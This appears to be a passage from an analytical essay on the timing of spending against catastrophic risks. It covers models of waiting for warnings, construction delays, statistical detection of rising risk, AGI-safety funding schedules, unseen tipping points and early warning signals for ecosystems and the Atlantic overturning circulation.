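The world starts in a calm state with no risk. Each year, a dangerous episode begins with probability *s*. It lasts *L* years, during which a catastrophe has a hazard rate of *h*. The catastrophe would cause a loss of *V*, and the interest rate is *r*. Lasting protection costs *K* and removes a share *e* of the hazard. A funder can buy the protection now or wait until the danger rises. If the funder waits, the protection takes *W* years to start working, and the world is exposed during that time.

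With protection already in place, the chance of getting through an episode is exp(−(1−*e*)*hL*). A funder who waits faces the full hazard for the first *W* years, which multiplies that chance by exp(−*ehW*). So waiting adds

*D(W) = exp(−(1−e)hL) × (1 − exp(−ehW))*

to the chance of catastrophe in an episode. Putting off the purchase for one calm year saves the interest, *rK*. It also brings a chance *s* that the episode begins that year and finds the funder unprepared, at an expected cost of *D* × *V*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if

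*rK > s × D(W) × V.*

Every calm year is the same as the last, so the comparison between buying protection now and waiting does not change over time. The funder should therefore either buy at once or wait for the warning, however long it takes.

Suppose episodes begin once every 50 years on average (*s* = 2%), last 20 years and carry a 5% hazard rate. Protection halves the hazard, and the interest rate is 3%.

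| Funder's position | Chance of catastrophe in an episode | Waiting pays if *K* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Protected beforehand | 39.3% | – |
| Waits, window of 9 months | 40.5% | 0.75% of *V* |
| Waits, window of 9 months, misses one warning in five | 45.0% | 3.8% of *V* |
| Waits, window of 5 years | 46.5% | 4.8% of *V* |
| Never notices the episode | 63.2% | 16% of *V* |

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a funder with a nine-month window should wait to buy any protection that costs more than about $7.5 billion. With a five-year window, the threshold is about $48 billion. The funder should therefore delay a $20 billion programme if the response is quick but start it now if the response is slow, even though the danger, the loss and the programme are the same.

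A funder who misses one episode in five but responds to the rest within nine months is nearly as badly off as one who takes five years every time, and the missed episodes account for 84% of the first funder's extra risk. These figures rest on the harsh assumption that a missed episode goes unnoticed for all 20 years. Still, a funder with a fast response team will often gain more by making sure warnings get through than by making the team faster.

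False alarms reduce the gain from waiting but don't change the condition for it, because a funder who buys lasting protection after a false alarm has only bought it too early and would have needed it eventually. For the $20 billion programme with the nine-month window, waiting is worth about $7.5 billion with no false alarms and about $2.5 billion with one every ten years. The condition stays the same only if the protection lasts. An evacuation protects nobody once people have gone home, so every false alarm costs the full amount again.

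A higher hazard rate does not always strengthen the case for early protection. At 20% a year instead of 5%, an episode ends in catastrophe about 86% of the time even with protection in place from the start, because the protection removes only half of the hazard. Waiting then adds slightly less risk than it does at 5%, since such weak protection makes little difference against an extreme danger whenever the funder buys it.

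### When the loss is too large to price

The condition compares sums of money, and it stops being useful when *V* is vast. If a catastrophe would kall all eight billion people, valuing each life at $1 million makes *V* $8,000 trillion, and that value per life is low by the standards of regulators in rich countries. With the nine-month window, waiting would be the better choice only if protection cost more than $60 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual output. Counting future generations would raise that threshold further. For practical purposes, interest savings never justify delaying protection against a risk of this kind.

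A government that could borrow freely would buy the protection. But a charitable foundation, or an agency with a fixed grant, cannot buy everything that passes the test. Its money has no better use than reducing the risk, so it needs to know whether the same budget will reduce the risk more if spent later. *V* multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it drops out.

In the same illustration, protection that starts late works for *L* − *W* years instead of *L*, so it has to remove a larger share of the hazard to do as much good:

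*share needed later = e × L / (L − W).*

If spending the budget now removes 50% of the hazard, spending it after a nine-month window has to remove 52% to justify waiting, or 67% after five years. If one warning in five is missed, the nine-month figure rises to 62%.

Interest alone might be enough to raise the share of the hazard removed from 50% to 62%. In a calm spell of average length, 50 years, money growing at 3% a year becomes 4.4 times as much, a little over two doublings. Each doubling would have to remove about another 6 percentage points of the hazard. That seems possible for stockpiles and less likely for research, where Dai and others doubted that late money achieves much. Many calm spells will also be much shorter than average, so the fund will have less time to grow.

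Learning which danger is coming can matter far more than earning interest. Suppose there are ten equally likely dangers and a budget that can protect against only one. A funder who picks one now will be protected in one episode out of ten, and the chance of catastrophe in an episode is about 61%. A funder who waits to see which danger appears faces a 40.5% chance with a nine-month window and a 46.5% chance with a five-year one. This is the same option value as in the land example, and it explains Ord's advice against narrow early research. The advantage disappears if one form of protection works against most of the ten dangers, or if the warning does not reveal which one is coming.

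### Projects that take years to finish

In the factory example, the firm could start selling as soon as it decided to build. Real projects take longer. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, describe how Bar-Ilan and Strange in 1996 added to the standard model a fixed lag between investment and income, and the right to abandon the project partway through. With the lag, more uncertainty about demand can lead the firm to invest sooner, the opposite of the usual result.

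If a firm can build without a lag, it loses little by waiting for a high price, because it can start selling almost as soon as the price rises. If building takes several years, a firm that waits will miss the high prices during those years. More uncertainty means that prices could rise further, which makes being late more expensive. They could also fall further, but a firm that has started building can stop and lose only what it has spent so far.

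The effect of uncertainty on investment depends on the length of the lag. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a version of the model exactly and found that uncertainty still discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and high uncertainty discourages it, and the encouraging range widens as the lag grows. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that in the limiting case of a long enough lag and no discounting, the best plan is the same as it would be if the future were certain. Information that arrives during the wait then doesn't change when or how much the firm should build. According to Delaney, in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, the usual effect can also reverse for investors who cannot put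 probabilities on the outcomes.

Protection against a catastrophe fits this pattern fairly well, with the dangerous episode in place of the high price. The protection is worth most during the episode, when a funder who waited does not have it yet. Jeon and Nishihara cite a study in which new industrial plants took about two years to build. A response that begins with building a vaccine plant would therefore leave people unprotected for at least two years. In the illustration, waiting would then be the better choice only if the protection cost more than about 2% of *V*.

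The right to abandon a project is a reason to split it into stages. Design, permits, trials and staff training usually take a long time and cost much less than construction. A funder can pay for them during the calm years and leave construction until the warning, which is one way of buying standby capacity. In the illustration, cutting the window from five years to nine months is worth up to 0.12% of *V* a year to a funder who is going to wait anyway. The €160 million that the European Union budgeted each year for its standby vaccine plants would be worth spending if the plants shortened the window by that much and a pandemic cost more than about €130 billion. COVID-19 cost many times more, so the plants could be worth the money even if they shortened the window by much less.

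Construction times are uncertain. Work on Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor, began in 2005, was due to finish in 2009, and finished in 2022. Jeon and Nishihara prove that this kind of uncertainty always makes firms invest earlier if the average construction time stays the same. An early finish brings in income sooner, and because the firm discounts the future, it gains more from an early finish than it loses from an equally late one. Their result does not carry over well to protection with a deadline. A sea wall finished two years before a storm protects no better during it than one finished a week before, and one finished a week after is no use in that storm. A funder with a deadline should therefore plan for a slower build than average.

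### How quickly anyone can notice

Part of the exposed window is the delay in noticing that the risk has risen, and for some risks there is a mathematical limit on how short that delay can be. Suppose the danger produces precursors, such as small outbreaks or laboratory accidents, that happen occasionally in calm times and more often when the risk rises. An observer who sees three in a year has to decide whether the rate has gone up or it was just a bad year, and sounding the alarm sooner means more false alarms.

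*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, describes how he set out this trade-off in 1971. He considered every procedure that runs for at least some average time γ between false alarms when nothing has changed, and looked for the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately

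*delay ≈ ln γ / I,*

where *I* is the information that the observations provide per year once the rate has risen. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the formula to catching the point where a language model starts making things up, gives the intuition. Each new observation adds some evidence on average, and a stricter limit on false alarms means that more evidence has to build up before anyone can sound the alarm.

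CUSUM, a procedure the statistician E. S. Page had already invented, reaches Lorden's limit. It keeps a running score that rises when the observations look more like danger and falls when they look more like calm, but never below zero. The alarm goes off when the score passes a set level. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the average step is downward before the change and upward after it, and that the size of the average step after the change is the information *I*.

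For precursors that happen independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the rate rises from one a year to two. Each precursor adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, and each year that passes takes off 1. An average calm year therefore lowers the score by 0.31, and an average dangerous year raises it by 0.39. In general, when the rate rises from *a* to *b*,

*I = b ln(b/a) − (b − a).*

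If people will accept one false alarm in 50 years, ln γ is 3.9, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of about ten years in detecting the doubling. If the rate instead rises from one a year to ten, *I* is about 14, and the delay is about 0.3 years.

The ten-year figure is too pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that Lorden's result holds as the false alarm rate goes to zero, but one false alarm for every 50 or so precursors is not especially rare. Calculating the CUSUM delay directly gives about five years for the doubling and about four months for the tenfold rise. With the doubling, the funder would be in the five-year row of the table even if protection worked as soon as the alarm sounded. With the tenfold rise, four months to notice and five to respond would give the nine-month window.

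When the signal is faint, allowing only one false alarm in 500 years roughly doubles the detection delay, to about ten years. If a wider network picks up ten times as many precursors, so that the rate rises from 10 a year to 20 instead of from 1 to 2, the delay falls from about five years to about one. This is a strong reason to pay for monitoring during the calm years, in addition to the need for a baseline that USGS found at volcanoes. These calculations assume that the observer knows the calm rate and how far it will rise. Real observers know neither with much confidence, and will usually take longer to detect the change.

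A risk without precursors cannot be monitored in this way. If the observations look the same before and after the probability rises, *I* is zero and waiting longer will not produce an alarm. The last row of the table then applies, unless the funder gets another kind of warning, such as an intelligence report of a weapons programme.

### Funds that choose when to spend

In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) tested several simple models of how charitable funds with fixed budgets should time their spending against existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final), and found that the models did not strongly favour either giving now or giving later.

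In the simplest one, a donor gives everything either now or in a century, and the spending lowers the annual risk permanently. Once the sums are large, each doubling of the total roughly halves the risk. Halving the risk doubles the time that humanity can expect to last, so the expected length of the future grows in proportion to the money. Waiting a year multiplies the money by 1 + *r*, and humanity survives the year with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the annual risk. The donor should wait if

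*(1 + r)(1 − p) > 1,*

which for small numbers means that the interest rate is higher than the annual risk. The published estimates that Dickens collected averaged 0.23% a year, and the highest was 0.71%, so almost any ordinary return on investments favours waiting. But the donor will reach the same conclusion next year and every year after that, and never spend anything. In reality the fund would eventually own a large part of the world's wealth and could not go on growing at the same rate.

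A donor has more reason to spend early if others will spend large sums later, because early spending makes it more likely that humanity survives to benefit from those sums. Take a donor with $1 billion who faces a risk of 0.2% a year that the first $10 million would halve. If nobody else spends, waiting is better at any interest rate above 0.2%. If the rest of the world will spend $100 billion a century from now, waiting is better only above 3.2%, and if it will spend $1 trillion, only above 5.5%. If the first halving costs $100 billion instead, others must spend about $10 trillion for a similar effect. If spending brings in new donors, that is another reason to start sooner, as Ord argued. If protection wears off, the donor should spend part of the budget in each period.

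In all of these models, the annual risk stays the same until somebody spends money to reduce it, so there is no warning. The gain from waiting comes almost entirely from interest. A reliable warning would strengthen the case for waiting in the simplest model, because the donor would accept only the extra risk from the exposed window in calm years, rather than the whole annual risk.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes a warning in its model of a single funder, who has about $4 billion and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, and later by 8.5%. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, both with strongly diminishing returns. Doubling annual spending on research produces only 23% more research. Influence loses half its value in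 under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

In most of their scenarios, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of the fund each year in the 2020s, whereas they thought funders were spending at most 3%. The rate is highest when the problem is difficult and the median date for AGI is 2030. It is about 12% when the difficulty is medium and the median date is 2040. Saving does better when the fund is small and extra spending would barely raise the chance of success, because a larger sum later can reach the level where more money has a large effect. The best schedule is usually only 5 to 15% better than spending each year's growth and keeping the fund constant, so a funder who gets the timing somewhat wrong does not lose much.

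In an alternative model, the funder builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them up in a period of intense work. The best strategy under this model is much more patient. With a median date of 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of this capacity a year at first. The two models give different results partly because they cover different resources, money and capacity. A funder could follow both by spending money quickly to build capacity and then holding that capacity back.

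The model's inputs, around 40 in all, are rough. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth he used to calculate the fund's size belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the paper came out. In the main model, a saved fund can only grow until the funder spends it. In late November 2022, Cook added a version in which the fund can also shrink, and the best constant spending rate in that version was 4 to 6% a year.

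Cook and Corlouer's main results assume no warning. They also model a warning, which they call a fire alarm. It is unusually good, because it always goes off and tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. The funder can spend only part of the fund in the time left, to allow for doubts about whether the alarm is real and for the difficulty of moving money quickly. An alarm six months before AGI, with 10% of the fund available, improves the result by 36% compared with no alarm. An alarm a year before, with 20% available, improves it by 56%.

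In the main model, an alarm this reliable raises the best rate of spending beforehand instead of favouring saving, which somewhat surprised Cook and Corlouer. Their assumptions about what happens after the alarm probably explain this result. They expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people able to help, so that ten times as much money would produce only 12% more research in those months. Twice as much existing research would produce 23% more. The alarm therefore makes early research more valuable but adds little to the value of savings.

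In the version that Cook added in November, money is as productive after the alarm as before it. He expected that removing the alarm from this version would raise the recommended rate of spending, so here the alarm is a reason to save. Even with a perfect warning, then, the choice between saving and spending depends on whether money can buy much in the last few months, which is the question that divided Hanson and Dai.

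## Thresholds that may be crossed before anyone knows

A volcano that starts to steam, or a run of laboratory accidents, shows people that danger is rising, but some dangers give no sign when they cross a threshold. The melting of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, may speed up only decades after the climate passes the temperature at which the ice sheet can no longer recover. With such a danger, a funder waiting for a warning has to judge how likely it is that the catastrophe is already on its way.

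Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Review of Economic Studies, 2026) models this situation. A planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected with a virus. Letting the stock grow brings benefits, but crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which strikes after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. A skater who hears the first crack can still turn back, and will come to less harm if the ice breaks near the shore. In the model, though, the planner gets no such warning and learns that the threshold was crossed only when the catastrophe strikes.

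They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a country raises its stock in a single jump, and the jump has a probability *p* of having crossed the threshold. If it did, the catastrophe has a hazard rate of *a* from then on. After *t* quiet years, Bayes' rule gives

*legacy = p × exp(−at) / (p × exp(−at) + 1 − p).*

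With *p* at 20%, the legacy falls like this:

| Quiet years since the jump | Legacy, average delay 20 years | Legacy, average delay 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 13% | 18% |
| 20 | 8% | 17% |
| 50 | 2% | 13% |

With the 20-year delay, the planner's estimate of the hazard rate starts at 1% a year (20% × 5%) and falls to 0.1% after 50 quiet years, although nobody has done anything to reduce the risk. With the 100-year delay, 50 quiet years are much weaker evidence of safety. People who are reassured by a long run of safe years implicitly assume that the delay is short.

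The legacy also depends on when the stock grew. If half of the 20% comes from a rise 40 years ago and half from a rise this year, the legacy with a 20-year delay is about 12% instead of 20%. Two countries with the same stock today can therefore reasonably hold different beliefs about whether they are safe.

### Bolder or more cautious

If a catastrophe is probably coming anyway, restraint may be pointless, or it may be the last chance to limit the damage. Liski and Salanié determine which by comparing two levels of the stock. *QD* is the level a planner would aim for if certain that the catastrophe was coming. *QE* is the level at which a planner would stop trying higher levels if certain that it was not.

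Let *m* be the net gain from raising the stock by one unit, ignoring any catastrophe, and let *D* be the damage if the catastrophe strikes. *D′* is the amount that one more unit of stock adds to that damage, and *ρ* is the chance that one more unit crosses the threshold, given that the stock has not crossed it so far. With a discount rate of *r*, the two levels satisfy

*at QD: m = a/(a + r) × D′*

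*at QE: m = a/(a + r) × ρD.*

The fraction *a/(a + r)* adjusts for the delay. With a 20-year average delay and a 3% discount rate, the planner counts future damage at 62.5% of its full value. The remaining difference is that *D′* represents the harm from making a certain catastrophe slightly worse, while *ρD* represents the harm from taking a small chance of starting one.

If the damage hardly depends on the stock, *QD* is higher than *QE*, and a higher legacy makes the planner bolder. Cutting back would barely reduce the damage, so the planner enjoys the benefits while they last. If the damage rises steeply with the stock, *QD* is lower than *QE*, and a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious.

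Liski and Salanié simulate both cases for a pandemic that might overwhelm the health system. When the planner puts production first, the two targets, *QE* and *QD*, are 50 and 110 infections, in arbitrary units. Infections start at 32 and the planner lets them rise to a level between the targets. That level is higher when the initial legacy is higher. When the planner puts more weight on deaths and starts late, with infections already at 230, any legacy above zero leads to an immediate full lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the planner relaxes the lockdown and infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change where infections end up.

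Their carbon budget model makes the switch easy to calculate. Suppose that emitting a tonne is worth 1 today and would make a catastrophe worse by 3, and that past emissions already exceed *QE*. If the catastrophe is certain, the tonne's expected damage is 0.625 × 3, or about 1.9. The planner should start removing carbon if the legacy is above 1/1.9, or 53%, and otherwise hold the stock where it is. If each tonne would make the catastrophe worse by only 1, emitting is worthwhile even when the catastrophe is certain. A planner who starts below *QE* then emits up to a limit that rises with the legacy. Above a critical legacy there is no limit, and the planner knowingly emits enough to make the catastrophe certain.

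When damage rises steeply with the stock, the best timing is roughly the reverse of a reactive strategy. The planner sacrifices most at the start, when the suspicion that a threshold has been crossed is highest, and eases off as years pass without a catastrophe. A funder who waited for a visible sign would do nothing in those early years, because the catastrophe is the first visible sign in this model.

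A high legacy seems to call for boldness when the catastrophe would kill everyone, because the loss is the same whatever the stock is at the time. But the planner in this model can only raise or lower the stock, so this fatalistic result holds only where nothing else can be done once the process has started. A funder should be fairly sure of that before relying on it. If shelters, vaccines or an emergency repair could still help during the delay, a high legacy would be a reason to pay for them immediately.

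Liski and Salanié suggest that the legacy could explain why the Nordic countries responded so differently to COVID-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, thought nobody could contain the virus, which Liski and Salanié interpret as belief in a high legacy. Finland and Norway acted as though they could still prevent the worst. The comparison illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the model could also have fit the opposite pattern. In their simulation with more weight on deaths, a high legacy leads to a longer lockdown.

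### Models with no doubt about the past

Earlier economists mostly avoided the question of whether the catastrophe had already begun. In hazard-rate models, such as Clarke and Reed's, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends at most on the current stock, so the planner learns nothing from years without a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié point out that this amounts to fixing the legacy, the probability that the catastrophe has already begun, at 100%.

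In instant-learning models, the catastrophe strikes as soon as the stock crosses the threshold. If it hasn't struck, the planner knows that the current level is safe, so the legacy is always zero. Tsur and Zemel showed in 1994 that there is a range of levels at which the planner should keep the stock where it is, because going higher is too risky and going lower gives up benefits for no gain in safety. Applied to Greenland, the instant-learning assumption would imply that today's temperature must be safe because the ice sheet has not collapsed yet.

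After 50 quiet years in the example with a 20-year delay, the danger is still 5% a year under a hazard-rate model, zero under an instant-learning model, and 0.1% under the model with a delay. A funder who uses either of the older models without noticing what it assumes about the past could get the timing badly wrong.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026) independently developed a similar model in *Acting in the Darkness*. In their model, crossing an unseen threshold makes the hazard rate jump from zero to a fixed positive level, where it stays whatever people do afterwards. Liski and Salanié's random delay also has a constant hazard rate, so quiet years change people's beliefs in the same way in both models, and the table above applies to both. However, Guillouet and Martimort's decision-maker can only choose how fast to add to the stock, and cannot reduce it or soften the catastrophe.

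Three forces affect that choice. While the threshold may still lie ahead, the decision-maker goes slowly because crossing it is irreversible. Surviving suggests that the threshold is higher, which gives the decision-maker more to protect and so a reason to go even more slowly. But once the stock nears the highest level at which the threshold could be, the decision-maker is almost sure of having crossed it and speeds up again, towards whatever is best in the short run.

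Guillouet and Martimort also solve a case in which the decision-maker may already have crossed the threshold at the outset. This decision-maker acts more boldly at first than someone who knows that the threshold lies ahead, but more cautiously after surviving for a while. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) considers officials who hold biased beliefs and whose constitution cannot specify in advance what to do in every situation. If the officials are too pessimistic and overestimate the chance that it is already too late, they take too many risks early on. Under broad conditions, the best policy is then a cap on early actions. Such a cap is useful when a warning may never come, because it takes effect without one.

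### Better information and bolder steps

A threshold may be detectable in advance if something measurable changes as the system approaches it. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) models a warning based on an indicator that rises as a system nears its tipping point, the threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. A manager, who might be setting a fishing quota, receives a signal when the indicator passes a trigger value. The manager sees only whether the signal has come and uses that to update beliefs about the tipping point.

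The absence of a warning signal is good news, which encourages the manager to go further. As a result, the warning system can raise the overall chance of crossing the tipping point, even though the manager has better information and uses it better.

A made-up example shows roughly how large the effect is. The tipping point is equally likely to lie at any of ten steps, and a manager takes the next step only if the chance of crossing it is 10% or less. Without a warning system, the manager stops after one step, because the next has a one in nine chance of crossing, or about 11%. The manager then gets a warning system that gives no false alarms but detects only some of the cases in which the next step would cross the tipping point.

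| Share of dangerous steps caught | Most steps the manager will take | Average number of safe steps | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 8 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 9% |

The system that catches half of the dangerous steps is the worst for safety. When it gives no warning, the manager is reassured enough to continue through five steps, but at each one the system misses half of the tipping points. The manager still benefits, because the average number of safe steps nearly quadruples. Only a very reliable system makes the manager both safer and better off.

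In the full model, the system also makes the early steps more cautious. *Balancing the Risk of Tipping* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the same pattern of cautious early steps and bolder later ones. This is probably because a small step gives the indicator a chance to react before the manager crosses the tipping point, whereas a big step might skip the warning zone. The ten-step example leaves this out because all its steps are the same size.

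Whoever sets the trigger has to trade off safety and profit. *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, a University of Augsburg summary from Diekert's institute, puts the sensible range between the trigger value that reduces risk most and the one that adds the most economic value. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) later found in *Early warning systems* that the best design depends on how large the damage could be and how much risk the decision-maker will accept. A trigger that suits a fishery, where a collapse is costly but survivable, could therefore be wrong for a larger catastrophe.

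The result applies to people whose own actions push the system towards the tipping point. Volcano monitoring cannot make an eruption more likely, though it may encourage people to live closer to the summit. The model also describes what a rational manager should do. Experiments, including a laboratory game with a warning signal, can test whether real people grow bolder when no signal comes.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

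The indicators most studied by ecologists and climate scientists rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. A marble in a deep bowl settles quickly after a push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to settle and rolls further from the middle. If the bowl flattens completely, the marble rolls away.

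Researchers can look for slowing recovery in ordinary measurements without disturbing the system themselves, because weather and other events disturb it all the time. If a disturbance dies away at a rate *α* per year, the correlation between one year's measurement and the next is exp(−*α*), and the variance is proportional to 1/*α*. If *α* falls from 1 to 0.2, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and the variance becomes five times as large. The time a disturbance takes to shrink by half rises from about eight months to about three and a half years.

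There is some evidence that early warning signals work outside theory. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, re-examined three records of abrupt climate changes at the end of the last ice age. They found robust signs of slowing down before the sudden warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold period about 12,000 years ago, and less clear signs before the other two changes. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 20 years of case studies and found that most early warning indicators performed well in the majority of them.

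That record probably overstates how well the indicators work. People who study a past collapse know that it happened, and they can choose which variable to examine and how to filter it. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, warn that such choices can produce accurate signals of past tipping points and still give false alarms or missed warnings for future ones. A funder needs to know how an indicator performs when nobody yet knows whether a collapse will happen.

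*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews when these indicators fail. Many ecological records are too short or too sparse. A large random shock can knock a system out of a stable state that is still resilient, and conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. Either kind of collapse can happen without recovery slowing first. Slower recovery can also precede changes that aren't catastrophic, which gives false alarms. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the collapse.

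It is also hard to choose what to measure. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) notes that in a complex system, a variable picked in advance may show no significant warning signal, and some variables may show the opposite signal. Someone monitoring the wrong part of an ocean could see conditions seem to become more stable as the tipping point approached.

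### Warnings in simulated lakes

A simulation allows a fairer test of whether a warning comes in time, since the researcher knows where the tipping point is. In the fishery model by Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, large fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones. If the large fish become scarce, more of their young get eaten, and the lake can flip to a state dominated by small fish. *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* notes that the model grew out of experiments on whole lakes, so it is less abstract than most.

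Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that when angling caused the shift, managers could stop it by cutting the catch even ten years after it had begun. When the cause was shoreline building, which removed the fallen trees where young fish hide, managers had to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before the shift began. The deadlines for preventing the same collapse in the same lake therefore differed by more than half a century. Because the indicators rose sharply only once a shift was under way, they could warn managers in time to stop a shift caused by angling but not one caused by building.

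The Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that Biggs and colleagues wanted researchers to define critical indicator levels at which managers should act, rather than look for changes in the indicators. Such a trigger cannot help if the cause takes 45 years to reverse and the indicator stays flat until the end.

Different statistics can give somewhat earlier notice. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, tried six indicators on a simulated lake that pollution can turn green with algae. An indicator based on rapid fluctuations in the data gave the best advance warning, and it worked even with incomplete information about what was driving the change.

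Another approach is to fit a model of the lake to the measurements and use it to work out where the threshold lies. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, tested four methods of doing this. In their lake, the phosphorus level *X* changes each year according to

*X(next year) = X − bX + X^q / (1 + X^q) + a,*

where *a* is new pollution, *b* is the share of phosphorus that the lake loses and *q* governs how strongly the sediment releases phosphorus back into the water. Above a critical level, the release sustains itself and the lake stays green even if pollution stops. Singh and colleagues raised the pollution every 20 years so that the lake tipped around the middle of a century-long simulation. Each method started with guesses that made the lake seem more resilient than it was, and then updated them as noisy phosphorus measurements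 came in.

The methods' estimates improved fastest when the lake was close to tipping. Markov chain Monte Carlo, one of the most thorough methods, produced an estimate that approached the true probability of collapse only after a strong signal had appeared in the data. Conditions were favourable, because the methods had the correct equation and needed to estimate only the starting level and the values of *b* and *q*. Singh and colleagues expected learning to be harder in a real lake, which has additional uncertainties.

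The equation helps to explain why. If *q* is 2 in one lake and 2.5 in another, the amounts of phosphorus released from their sediment differ by less than 0.01 when the phosphorus level is 0.1, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. At a level of 0.5, they differ by 0.05. Lakes with very different thresholds look almost the same while they are clean, so a manager can learn where the threshold lies only as the lake approaches it, when it may be too late for slow measures.

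### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water lighter and less likely to sink, so enough fresh water could shut the circulation down. Europe would then become much colder and rainfall would shift across the tropics. Scientists have tried to estimate when a shutdown would happen by looking for critical slowing down, which is when a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

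For a system that approaches a common type of tipping point at a steady pace, the square of the recovery rate *α* falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at the tipping point. Suppose researchers estimate that *α* was 1 in 1950 and 0.7 in 2000. Its square fell from 1 to 0.49 in 50 years, so it would reach zero in about 2048. But an error of 0.1 in the estimate for 2000 would shift that date by decades, to 2089 if the true value was 0.8 or to 2028 if it was 0.6.

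Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, made an estimate of this sort from sea surface temperatures since 1870. Their central date was around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. The range covers only statistical uncertainty. They assumed that the circulation has a tipping point, that it is steadily approaching that point, and that temperatures in one part of the ocean are a good guide to the whole circulation.

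Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) challenged these assumptions in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. Early temperature records have large gaps, and the methods used to fill them can create patterns that look like slowing down. When the team applied the extrapolation to different datasets and temperature measures, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. This range is a strong reason not to plan around the Ditlevsens' date, but it is not evidence that the circulation is safe, because the method is too uncertain to rule out an early collapse.

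Climate modelling suggests that even perfect data might not show when a collapse will happen. Huang (2025) ran a simplified model of the circulation many times with the same inflow of fresh water. Random variation made it collapse in some runs and not in others, and the usual slowing-down indicators did not reliably predict which. A neural network trained on the simulations did better, and could estimate an individual run's probability of collapse before the tipping began. How well it would work in the real ocean depends on how closely the ocean resembles the simplified model, and it can't be tested on past collapses because none was recorded with modern measurements.

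Ashwin and colleagues identify another problem that arises when one system tips and pushes a second, faster one over its own threshold. They ran 1,000 simulations of such a pair, took 100 in which the system being predicted tipped within a set time and 100 in which it did not, and tested how well extrapolation could tell the two groups apart. Extrapolation worked reasonably well for the slow system over short periods. It also worked to some extent for the fast system if the slow one pushed on it all the time. If the slow system pushed only while it was tipping, predictions for the fast one were no better than chance until the slow one had begun to tip.

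They give Greenland and the Atlantic circulation as a possible example, because an ice sheet releases most of its meltwater while it is collapsing. The circulation could show little sign of trouble through a long period of slow warming, and useful warning would begin only when the ice collapsed. Large ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt, so people might still have a good deal of time. If the first system collapsed faster, the same mechanism could leave them almost none.

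In 2025 scientists still disagreed about how close the circulation was to a threshold. A review in *Nature Geoscience*, summarised by the Planetary Security Initiative (2025), found observational evidence that the circulation, the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon were becoming less stable. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) argues that such signs can have other explanations.

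Full climate models give a mixed picture too. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) subjected 34 of them to extreme greenhouse gas levels or large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened, but in every model winds over the Southern Ocean kept it from collapsing completely. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025) examined high-emissions simulations that extend past 2100. In these, the deep mixing of northern waters in winter collapsed around the middle of this century, and the northern part of the circulation shut down decades later. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak, shallow circulation can survive after the northern overturning has stopped.

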